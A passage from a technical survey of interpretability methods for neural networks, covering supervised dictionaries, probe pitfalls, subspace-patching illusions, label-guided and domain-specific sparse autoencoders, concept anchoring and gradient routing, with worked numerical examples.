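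Both kinds of SAE had many latents with clear descriptions. But in one head that uses both names, the SAEs reliably learned latents for the answer and mostly failed to learn any for the repeated name, even though ablating either name's vectors had a similar effect on the output. The answer's vectors were slightly longer, and artificially shortening them led the SAEs to learn more latents for the repeated name, which is direct evidence for the energy argument. The SAEs also tended to split attributes with two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents without clear meanings.

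These results are now partly out of date. A year later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published a version that added TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. When the edit could remove one latent and add one, both types controlled the model nearly as well as the supervised dictionary, with TopK doing best. Both did better when the algorithm could choose any latents than when it was limited to those whose descriptions matched the attribute. SAEs with the original design remained markedly worse, so much of the earlier shortfall came from that design and not from the lack of labels.

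The newer SAEs still had considerable help, because they trained only on sentences from the task and the TopK version had exactly three active latents, to match the three attributes. The supervised dictionary also had help, since its attributes came from the earlier study of the same model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable attributes takes work and that their sentences all follow a few fixed patterns.

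### Missing labels and correlated concepts

Like a probe, a supervised dictionary misses whatever nobody labelled. It can also fail if the labels divide up the task differently than the model does, and Makelov and colleagues found that not every set of attributes gave a good approximation. When they fitted a set that was in principle more expressive than the one they had chosen, the resulting vectors nearly reproduced the original ones, which gave some support for their choice.

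Correlated concepts are harder to notice. Suppose German adds (3, 0) to a layer's activations and recipes add (0, 4). If three quarters of the German examples are recipes but only a quarter of the others are, the difference of means for German is (3, 2). Steering with it would make the output both more German and more like a recipe. If the researcher labels both concepts, fitting both vectors at once with least-squares regression recovers (3, 0) and (0, 4).

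Averages were enough for the name task because the three attributes were statistically independent in its sentences, but Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares in general. Even regression cannot correct for a concept that nobody labelled. The German vector will still include a recipe component unless the researcher notices the recipes and either labels or balances them.

### Information that the network does not use

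A probe can accurately detect information that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. The model would behave exactly as before, yet a probe could read the gender perfectly from the new neuron.

A powerful probe can also learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the activations. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) checks for this by giving each word a fixed, randomly chosen label. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. If the probe does nearly as well on this control task as on a real task such as predicting parts of speech, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the network represents them.

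*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reviews this debate. It lists other responses, such as reporting a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, and concludes that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be. Control tasks also leave the first problem unsolved, because a very simple probe could read the unconnected neuron and would therefore pass.

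### An illusion in subspace patching

Interventions can test whether the network uses a component, but they can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how exchanging activations along a direction can appear to transfer a concept between inputs. This can happen when the direction combines a part of the activation that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally inactive. The network does not normally connect these two parts.

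Their toy network has three hidden units and copies its input *x* to its output. The hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Along the direction halfway between the first two units, replacing the first input's component with the second's turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By this test the direction carries the input's value, although in normal use the first unit has no effect, the second is always zero, and the output comes entirely from the third.

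Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights partly remove, so a genuine representation can include such directions. Makelov and colleagues had tested for illusions by comparing an exchange along the full direction with an exchange along only the part that the next weights do not remove. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit, which is genuine, the full exchange gave 5 but the partial exchange gave 1.8, so the test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

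That figure depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length one. If the readable part is rescaled to length one, the exchange gives 5, the same as for the misleading direction. Either way, the test fails to pick out the misleading direction in this network. This is a problem for the test, but it does not make the misleading direction part of the network's normal computation.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the evidence from real models. On the name task, the direction in GPT-2's MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between its attention layers) produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, while a direction in the residual stream reached 70%. The earlier paper had relied on a measure of how far the model's preference between the two names shifted, which reached 46.7% in a case where only 4.2% of the answers changed as predicted. In its second experiment, on factual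 recall, the earlier paper had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the second fact's answer. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should fit a direction on many examples and test it on others. In earlier work on the language model Alpaca, directions found by alignment search reached about 85% even on kinds of input outside the training data.

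### Maps that fit any hypothesis

Alignment search usually allows only rotations, but networks may represent some concepts in ways that no rotation can isolate. Allowing any reversible map creates a different problem, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under a few conditions, every network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to every algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

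When an activation is unique to its input, an unrestricted map can use it to identify the input, work out the value the hypothesis assigns to that input, and store the value in a separate coordinate. After an exchange, the map can produce any activation that leads to the required output. The match is then no evidence of how the network itself reaches its answer.

Flexible maps can come close to this in practice. On the name task, a nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control, much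 like a control task for a probe.

Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map's accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the proof on this kind of test. They accept that the network implements all of those algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a model will handle new versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

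*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can align with the same network, so an algorithm that matches a network well may not be the only one that does.

Restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough either. *Parasite Features* tests the false hypothesis that the gender of an English subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". The researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates to find a component in a Pythia model. Swapping this component between sentences strongly shifted the verb in the predicted way, including on held-out sentences. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls the verb. The map connected them, so a difference in gender pushed the activation towards a different verb.

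The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Unlike in the toy network, neither direction has to be inactive or without effect in normal use.

The same thing happened with the hypothesis that the model carries a one, which is more plausible than the gender hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Earlier researchers had failed to find its carry with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. To check, the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space that the map had found. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but moving activations along the perpendicular diagonal was what changed the answer by ten.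 In a genuine case, subject-verb number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

They also ablated the two dimensions, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they ablated random pairs of dimensions. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not depend on these two dimensions to carry digits. It does not prove that the model ignores them, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

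## Training latents to fire on labelled examples

A dictionary built from labels contains only the concepts that somebody labelled, and an SAE trained without labels may have no good latent for the concept a researcher wants. Several methods combine the two approaches by training one SAE with a few latents reserved for named concepts. The researcher labels examples of these concepts, and the remaining latents account for everything else.

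### The label term

Before applying the ReLU, the encoder computes a number *a* for each latent, and the latent fires if *a* is positive. For a reserved latent, a standard function turns *a* into a probability that the concept is present:

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Let *y* be 1 if the example has the concept and 0 if it does not. The label term is the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train probes:

label term = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

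Adding it to the ordinary SAE loss gives

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁ + β × label term

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The third, the label term, is low when the reserved latent fires on labelled examples of its concept and not on the others. The constant β sets the weight of the label term relative to the other two. If there are several reserved latents, each has its own label term.

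Suppose a researcher reserves a latent for German. On one German text the encoder computes *a* = 2, so the latent fires, *p* is 0.88 and the label term is 0.13. On another German text it computes *a* = −2, so the latent doesn't fire, *p* is 0.12 and the label term is 2.13. For an English text, the label term is 0.13 when *a* = −2 and 2.13 when *a* = 2. The slope of the label term with respect to *a* is *p* − *y*, so training pushes *a* about seven times as hard on the German text where the latent didn't fire as on the one where it did.

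In the earlier three-neuron example, a German question has an ordinary SAE loss of 0.5 whichever latent has the German direction. Adding the label term with β = 1 brings the total to 0.63 if the reserved latent has that direction, and to 2.63 if a free latent has it and the reserved latent stays inactive at *a* = −2. The label term also helps with low-energy concepts. Giving a rare concept its own latent reduces an ordinary SAE's loss only slightly, but the label term is just as large for a weak concept as for a strong one.

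### Conditioned and guided autoencoders

*SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version for large language models, the sparse conditioned autoencoder. This is a single trained module attached to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The module takes the model's activations on a prompt as input, so it can detect a concept such as toxicity before the model generates any text. Researchers can then steer the output towards or away from the concept. *SCAR* covers toxicity, safety and writing style, and reports that steering did not reduce text quality on standard benchmarks. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* extends the method to several attributes at once, such as toxicity and style.

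A year later, the same group developed guided SAEs in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025). They tested the method on toxicity, writing style and private attributes, and reported finer control over the output with less damage to its quality.

They also introduced a score for how completely a single latent captures a concept. The score is the accuracy of predicting the concept from the top latent alone, multiplied by the average of a local and a global measure. The global measure is 1 minus the average accuracy gained by letting the classifier use further latents. If the top latent is 90% accurate and adding four more raises this to 91%, 92%, 93% and 94%, the average gain is 2.5 percentage points and the global measure is 0.975. If the top latent is only 70% accurate and the others raise this to 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the global measure falls to 0.825, because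 much of the concept lies outside the top latent. A latent that copies the top one adds no accuracy, so the global measure alone cannot detect copies.

### Binding concepts to latents after unsupervised training

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) add the labels only after the SAE has learned to reconstruct activations. They compare this to how companies train language models, first at length on general text and then more briefly to teach particular behaviour.

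Yang and colleagues first taught GPT-2 six facts about each of 1,000 invented people: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The questions came from templates such as "Where was … born?", so each one was labelled with the kind of fact it asked about. For each kind of fact, they used two templates for training and two for testing. They then froze the model and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, just before the answer. Their SAE had 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, which they call slots.

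In the first stage, the SAE made 100 passes over the data using only the reconstruction error. In the second, it made 500 passes using five terms:

| Term | What lowers it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the activation accurately | 1 |
| Sparsity | Weaker activations of the free latents | 0.001 |
| Label | Firing the right slot most strongly | 1 |
| Decorrelation | Slots and free latents that vary independently | 0.01 |
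| Answer | Predicting the answer's first token from the right slot | 0.5 |

Since each question asks for exactly one fact, the label term compares the slots with each other. It raises e to the power of each slot's activation and divides the result for the right slot by the total, which gives the probability *p* of the right slot. The term is −ln *p*. If the right slot has an activation of 3 and the other five have 0, *p* is 0.80 and the term is 0.22. If a wrong slot has the activation of 3 instead, *p* is 0.04 and the term is 3.22. This version depends only on the differences between the slots' activations, so it would not suit texts that contain several of the concepts at once.

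The slots worked well as detectors in the model's middle layers. At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active on every test question with familiar wording and on 91.2% of those with new wording. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. At layer 0, the correct slot was the most active on only 23.8% of questions, even with familiar wording, because activations this early mostly reflect the token itself, and the last token of a question contains little information about the rest of it.

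Yang and colleagues also tested 91 relations from a public database of facts. On average, the right slot was the most active 95.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 75.7% on new wordings or people. Two relations with only four and six examples did noticeably worse than the rest.

To test whether the directions could control the model's answers, they asked about one fact while adding another slot's direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations. For example, adding the university direction to a question about someone's birth date changed the answer from a date to "Wesleyan University". A swap counted as successful only if the model gave the correct university for that person. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time with α = 1, 85% with α = 2 and 23% with α = 10. The abstract gives the best rate as 94.8%, but the results table gives 84.7%. The table's figure agrees with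 the error analysis, which lists 154 failures in 1,000 swaps. In three quarters of those failures, the answer was still the right kind, such as a university that the person did not attend.

### Leakage into the free latents

The label term depends on when a reserved latent fires, but not on the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A free latent can therefore still represent the same concept as the reserved one. This is called leakage. In the extreme case, a latent reserved for German fires on every German text but has a direction of almost zero length, while a free latent reconstructs all of the German part of the activation. The label term and the reconstruction error would both be low, but removing the reserved latent would barely change the reconstruction, and adding its direction would not make the output more German.

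The sparsity penalty discourages such duplicates, but often only slightly. In the three-neuron example, an extra latent firing at strength 2 would raise the loss by 0.2. AlignSAE averages the penalty over 10,000 free latents and gives it a weight of 0.001, so a duplicate adds almost nothing to the loss. The first training stage makes duplicates more likely, because the free latents may already represent the concepts before training on the labels begins.

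The decorrelation term addresses this by adding up the squared covariance of every pair of a reserved latent and a free latent. Covariance is the average product of the two latents' deviations from their own averages. Suppose half the texts are German, and the reserved latent has an activation of 2 on those and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1, so it is always 1 above or below its average. A free latent with the same activations has the same deviations, so the covariance is 1. A free latent that fires on questions in any language has a covariance near 0 with the reserved latent.

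When Yang and colleagues removed the decorrelation term, the right slot was still the most active on 68.9% of questions with new wording, but the swap success rate fell from 84.7% to 4.6%, even at the best strength they tried. This is strong evidence that a latent can detect a concept while most of the concept's effect on the output comes from elsewhere, so a labelled latent's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is for steering.

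In the other ablations, removing the label term reduced both detection and control to about chance, as expected. When the answer term was removed instead, the right slot was the most active on only 17.2% of questions, even with the label term in place. Swaps still worked 72% of the time at a strength of 100, fifty times the usual strength. The answer term therefore seems to matter for training the slots, although the slots predict answers poorly. In one reported run, the answer term's loss was about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of around 3% for the correct first token.

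A latent for Berlin probably fires more often in German text than elsewhere, so the decorrelation term would penalise it even though Berlin and German are different concepts. As with the sparsity penalty, halving a free latent's activations and doubling the length of its direction lowers the term without removing any leakage, unless the method fixes that length or uses correlations instead of covariances.

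Yang and colleagues also report that an ordinary SAE spreads each kind of fact over hundreds or thousands of latents, while AlignSAE uses about one. However, their measure averages over only the reserved slots, so it cannot detect leakage into AlignSAE's free latents. The ablation is much better evidence that decorrelation works.

### When a reserved latent is only a classifier

Even without leakage, a reserved latent may be little more than a probe attached to the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts results from their training and may not reflect how the model itself divides up information. Their questions also specify which fact to retrieve, so a slot could do well by detecting words such as "born" or "college" without showing how the model looks up the answer.

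Yang and colleagues trained another GPT-2 on a harder task, answering two-step questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", using 20 kinds of relationship. The model had to name the intermediate person first and then the final one. The right slot was the most active at both steps on every question, but adding a different relationship's direction produced the answer that relationship implies only 7.86% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model computing its answer from activations at many positions in the text, while the swap changes a single position in one layer. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the slot captures only part of the computation.

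An ordinary SAE with the same design reached at most about 2.7% on this task. A linear probe identified the relationship with nearly 100% accuracy, but using its directions for the swaps also worked less well than using AlignSAE. Training a latent to both reconstruct and classify activations therefore gave somewhat better control than training it only to classify them. All the success rates were low, though, so the comparison shows a small advantage but does not show that the method works.

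On the two-step task, the model's accuracy on new questions stayed low for many passes over the data and then rose sharply, a pattern called grokking. Slots could identify the relationships well before this rise. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model organising its knowledge before learning to use it. The same result would appear if the slots simply detected the relationship from the question's wording before the model could use it, so detection accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations.

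Swaps are better evidence than detection, but the patching experiments described earlier show that swaps can also mislead. Ablating the reserved latent and repeating the training on a network with random weights would be useful checks here too.

### Pruning latents and adding requested ones

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) deletes the least useful latents of an existing SAE and adds new ones for requested concepts. The SAE has 65,536 latents and takes its input from the image encoder of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

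Each latent gets two scores. For interpretability, an automatic tool compares the images on which the latent fires with a list of concepts, names the latent after the closest match and records how close the match is. For steerability, the researchers hold the latent at a fixed value while they show a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and ask for a one-word description. The score is the similarity between LLaVA's answer and the latent's name. A latent named "dishwasher" produced the answer "Dishwasher", while one named "rubble" produced "Shadow".

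Only 18.8% of the latents scored above average on both measures, and 36.3% scored below average on both. The SAE had a matching latent for 96.3% of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but for only 55.3% of 7,827 concepts related to ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on. It had a matching latent for 28.0% of 20,000 common English words, although many such words do not describe anything visible.

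The method adds the two scores for each latent, keeps the best 30,000 latents and freezes them. It then checks the researcher's list of concepts and creates a new latent for each one that the kept latents do not cover. Three objectives, applied in turn, train the new latents:

1. The new encoder and decoder reduce the reconstruction error that the pruning left behind.
2. The new encoder learns to match CLIP's own estimate of how strongly each concept is present in the image.
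3. The reconstruction goes back through the new encoder, which should again produce CLIP's estimates. Only the new decoder changes in this step.

The basic label term affects only when a latent fires. The third objective makes up for this weakness by also training the direction that the latent adds, and including it raised steerability by 2.9%. CLIP replaces the human labeller, so the researcher has to supply only the names of the concepts. Labelling therefore takes very little human work, but the new latents learn CLIP's version of each concept, including its mistakes. Kulkarni and colleagues scored interpretability with a larger CLIP model than the one that supplied the labels, which helps, though the two models may well share some errors.

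Overall, they report gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability, averaged over two versions of LLaVA and an image generator. Scores for separate groups of latents in the first version of LLaVA show where its gains came from:

| Group of latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
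| New | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Almost all of the improvement in the averages comes from deleting weak latents. Adding the new latents raises interpretability only from 0.238 to 0.244 and slightly lowers steerability. A researcher could get similar averages from the original SAE by ignoring its worst latents. A better reason to add the new latents is that they cover concepts the researcher asked for and the original SAE lacked.

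### The effect on reconstruction

Pruning more than half of an SAE's latents loses information about the activations, and a few thousand new latents that must also match labels may not recover all of it. Kulkarni and colleagues train for reconstruction, which they expect to be difficult if they keep too few of the old latents. Their main comparisons cover interpretability and steering, but not how much of the lost reconstruction accuracy the new latents restored.

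Yang and colleagues report a reconstruction error about 1,100 times as large at layer 6, where the slots work best, as at layer 0. They attribute the higher error in middle layers to imposing the slot structure. Comparing the two layers doesn't cleanly test this explanation, because their activations may differ in size and in how hard they are to reconstruct. A better test would compare SAEs trained with and without labels on the same layer.

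Their more informative test was to omit the first, unsupervised training stage. This made the reconstruction error 61% higher and the sparsity term about 13 times as large, but the slots identified the facts about as well as they did with the stage included. The stage therefore mainly benefits the free latents. A researcher who wants only a detector could omit it, but one who also wants to study unlabelled concepts has good reason to keep it.

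### Fixing the pattern of zeros in advance

A method can make it impossible for a latent to fire on examples without its concept, rather than penalising it for doing so. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept a block of ten numbers. The block is zero for every example without the concept and holds the same ten values, learned jointly with the decoder, for every example with it. Because the labels determine which blocks are active, the method has no encoder, sparsity penalty or label term.

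The researchers applied this method to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from written prompts. The model first turns a prompt into a list of about 1.3 million numbers, which the method learns to rebuild. The researchers wrote about 1,500 prompts by combining attributes such as hair colour, eye colour, pose, setting and objects, so they knew the labels without annotating anything. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

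To edit an image, El Harzli and colleagues set one concept's block to zero, insert another's learned values and pass the rebuilt prompt to the image generator. In the main test, they changed brown hair to blond in settings where the training prompts contained no blond characters with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images by eye and found the right hair colour in all of them. They suggest that this may be an easy case and note that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. They did not compare the method with existing image-editing methods.

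The method is simpler than it looks. The decoder is linear and a concept's ten values never vary between examples, so each concept always adds the same vector:

*ĥ* = sum of *v*ₖ over the concepts *k* that are present

This has the same form as the supervised dictionary that Makelov and colleagues built for the name task, except for the average activation. Least-squares regression on the labels would find the best vectors directly. With this decoder, each concept contributes one fixed vector however large its block is, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate concepts more finely. They also describe how to add an encoder, which would let the values vary between examples, but they have not trained one.

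The method has no free latents, so nothing can leak into them. Anything unlabelled in the prompts must therefore go into the concepts' vectors or be left out of the reconstruction. Unlabelled correlations, like the earlier one between German and recipes, could explain some of the unwanted changes to the images. The method must also be given the concepts present in an example before it can represent that example, so it cannot detect concepts in new prompts without an encoder.

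### Anchoring a concept while the network trains

All of these methods work on a network that has finished training, so the latent may differ from the network's own representation. Researchers can avoid this by choosing where in the network a concept will be represented before the network learns it. The component is then part of the network by design, but researchers learn from it how that network works, not how an ordinarily trained one does.

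Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this with small networks that compress and rebuild colours. Each colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The encoder turns these into a vector of four or five activations, which the network rescales to unit length, and the decoder turns that vector back into a colour. The researchers wanted red to lie along the first dimension, in the direction *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0).

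Training minimises the error in the rebuilt colour and two other terms. The anchor term applies only to examples labelled as red and equals 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activation and *v*. The separation term applies to all pairs of colours in a batch and is the average of their cosine similarities, each raised to the power of 100. A pair with a similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 only about 0.00003, so the term pushes apart colours whose activations point in almost the same direction and has little effect on the rest.

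Training worked with very few labels. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labelled "red", and the labels were noisy, since the same colour could be labelled in one batch and not in another. In most of the experiments described here, about 0.1% of the examples had a second label that drew vivid colours towards the first two dimensions, but Fraser and Wielopolski report that controlling red does not require this second label. All 60 training runs with different seeds produced the intended arrangement.

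Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. The first subtracts the red part of the activation while the network runs:

*h*new = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

This raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28 and left the errors on the six other colours in the comparison unchanged. If the decoder returned mid-grey when it received no information, the error would be 0.25, because each of the three colour values would be wrong by 0.5.

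The second way deletes the dimension permanently by zeroing the weights that write to it and read from it. This raised the error on red by 0.33, but also raised the error on cyan, the opposite colour, by 0.34. The anchor term had attracted red to the dimension without stopping other colours from using it. This is the reverse of the leakage in AlignSAE, since other concepts entered the reserved space.

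To keep other colours out, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that push all colours away from the red dimension and direction. They made these terms strongest early in training. The anchor still pulls examples labelled red towards the red direction. In a network trained this way, deleting the red dimension raised the error on red by 0.34 and left cyan intact. For comparison, replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of one third.

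These figures come from the most selective of the best models in each set of 60, so a typical run would do worse. Across runs, a colour's similarity to red explained 95% of the variation in error after temporary removal, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After permanent deletion it explained 86%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so permanent deletion was less dependable even with the extra terms.

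Colours are also an unusually easy case, because people can define red exactly and measure how similar two colours are. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that language may need a larger share of labels, since its concepts are more complicated and people disagree about them. In a transformer, information might bypass the anchored layer through the residual stream. It is also unclear how many concepts a network could anchor before the extra terms interfere with its main task.

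### Routing the gradients

Gradient routing controls where a network learns something without specifying a direction for it. For each example, ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the loss. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. Most masks in its applications contain only ones, which let a gradient through, and zeros, which block it.

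Suppose a researcher wants the first of three neurons in a layer to learn German. On a text labelled as German, the mask for the layer is (1, 0, 0). The next layer still receives all three activations, say (2, 1, 3), so the mask does not change the network's output. But it changes the gradients flowing back to the three neurons, for example from (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0, 0). Training on the text then updates the weights that produce the first neuron's activation but not those that produce the other two. On other texts the mask might be (1, 1, 1), which is ordinary training, or (0, 1, 1), which reserves the first neuron for German.

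The method needs little extra code, because standard training software can already block a gradient without changing the activation. Researchers can assign masks to single tokens, whole documents or any other labelled group, and can leave some examples and parts of the network unmasked. The first neuron learns whatever helps the network with its ordinary task on German text. The loss has no label term, so training does not reward the neuron for classifying German correctly.

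The mask does not guarantee that only the chosen neurons learn the concept. If the researcher labels only some of the German texts, the unlabelled ones train all three neurons as usual, and the other two may learn German from them. Later layers can also learn from the labelled texts unless the researcher masks their gradients too. To find out how much German the network learned elsewhere, the researcher can ablate the chosen neurons after training and measure how much German the network can still process.

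## Directing a dictionary by the choice of examples

A researcher has to name a concept before reserving a latent or routing a gradient for it. Researchers often cannot name the concepts they want but know which texts probably contain them. For example, they may want the concepts in medical exam questions, or everything a model has learned about one person. They can then choose the examples an SAE trains on and use the SAE to find the concepts. Some methods use only target data, while others add background data on which the wanted latents should not activate.

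### Training on target data alone

A researcher can raise a concept's energy, and so make the SAE more likely to represent it, by changing the SAE's training data. A concept present at strength 10 in one activation in a thousand has an energy of only about 0.1. In a narrower set of texts, where it occurs in one activation in twenty, its energy is 4.75. The model represents the concept exactly as before, but a latent for it now lowers the SAE's loss much more. The SAE also no longer needs latents for sport or cookery if the texts never mention them.

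*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) isolates the effect of the training data. It compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small Qwen chat model, one on chat transcripts and the other on web text. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

| Training text | Test text | Average active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
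| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% |

Each SAE explained more of the variance with fewer latents on the kind of text it was trained on. The researchers trained only one SAE on each data set, so they could not measure how much the results vary between seeds. They also describe a milder option of keeping the general text and mixing in extra examples of one topic. In earlier work they cite, adding text about bioweapons gave an SAE more latents for that topic.

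Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a method for researchers who have only a few examples from the subject they want to study. They started from an estimate that an SAE may need a billion latents to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They took about 9,200 tokens from physics papers, searched a large collection of web pages for similar passages, and continued training a general SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found, without enlarging its dictionary.

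Searching for passages by shared words worked reasonably well when the test text was also physics papers, but poorly on physics questions written in another format. Searching by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, worked better on both. Training repeatedly on the original physics examples helped on similar papers but hurt on the questions, probably because the SAE learned the format of the papers along with the physics.

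To check whether the specialised SAE covered rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction promoted most. Together, these lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists for an SAE given further training on general web text. Since both SAEs had extra training, the difference comes from the choice of text.

They also tested whether SAEs could reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers ablated the latents through which gender affected its decisions, then tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The lowest accuracy among these four groups was 24.4% before the ablation, 76.0% after it with general SAEs,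 and 88.5% with SAEs specialised on text retrieved using only five biographies. The specialised SAEs' advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after the ablation (89.0% against 89.5%). They also used labelled, balanced data to choose which latents to ablate, so the method as a whole needed labels.

In a variation on this test, Muhamed and colleagues kept only an eighth of each general SAE's latents, and worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%. Specialised training of these smaller SAEs raised it to 78.8%, slightly above the accuracy with the full-sized general SAEs. This fits the idea that narrow data free up capacity, but some of the gain may have come from letting the SAEs adjust to their smaller size, which further training on general text might also have done.

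Rare concepts can still lose out within a narrow data set, because the usual loss is an average. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) × ln(average of e^(*t* × loss))

If nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4. With *t* = 10 the tilted loss is 4.77, close to the worst case, so training concentrates on the tenth example. SAEs trained this way covered more of the rare physics tokens. A language model's descriptions of their latents also predicted more accurately when the latents would fire, whereas specialised training without the tilt had not improved these predictions. But the tilted latents fired on more of the text, and the researchers expect them to give less precise control.

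### SAEs for medical text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that interpretability research should move from general SAEs to SAEs confined to a single domain. They trained SAEs from scratch on about 195,000 medical questions with answers, using one layer of Google's Gemma 2 models, and compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the same models, at matching dictionary sizes.

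The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. Replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions also harmed its predictions less. Some advantage on medical text is unsurprising, given how the chat and web SAEs performed on each other's data.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. If a dictionary lacks a direction for some concept, the reconstruction error will contain that direction whenever the concept is present, so a linear map from the activation can predict part of the error. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller, and such a map predicted them less well, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer concepts of the kind an SAE can represent.

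The paper lists medical latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the sense of taste. Its list for Gemma Scope includes latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Descriptions of the latents on both lists predicted when they fired with F₁ scores above 0.9, so the lists differ mainly in subject. Both lists are selected examples, so they do not show what share of either dictionary is medical.

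About 94% of the questions came from one collection of medical entrance exams, so the domain is closer to exam questions than to medicine as a whole. The SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that, at that scale, a second medical SAE might reconstruct just as well as the first but learn many different latents. O'Neill and colleagues expect narrow training to reduce feature absorption too, but they did not measure it. They consider the usual test, which uses the first letters of words, unsuitable for medical concepts.

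### Why such latents may fire elsewhere

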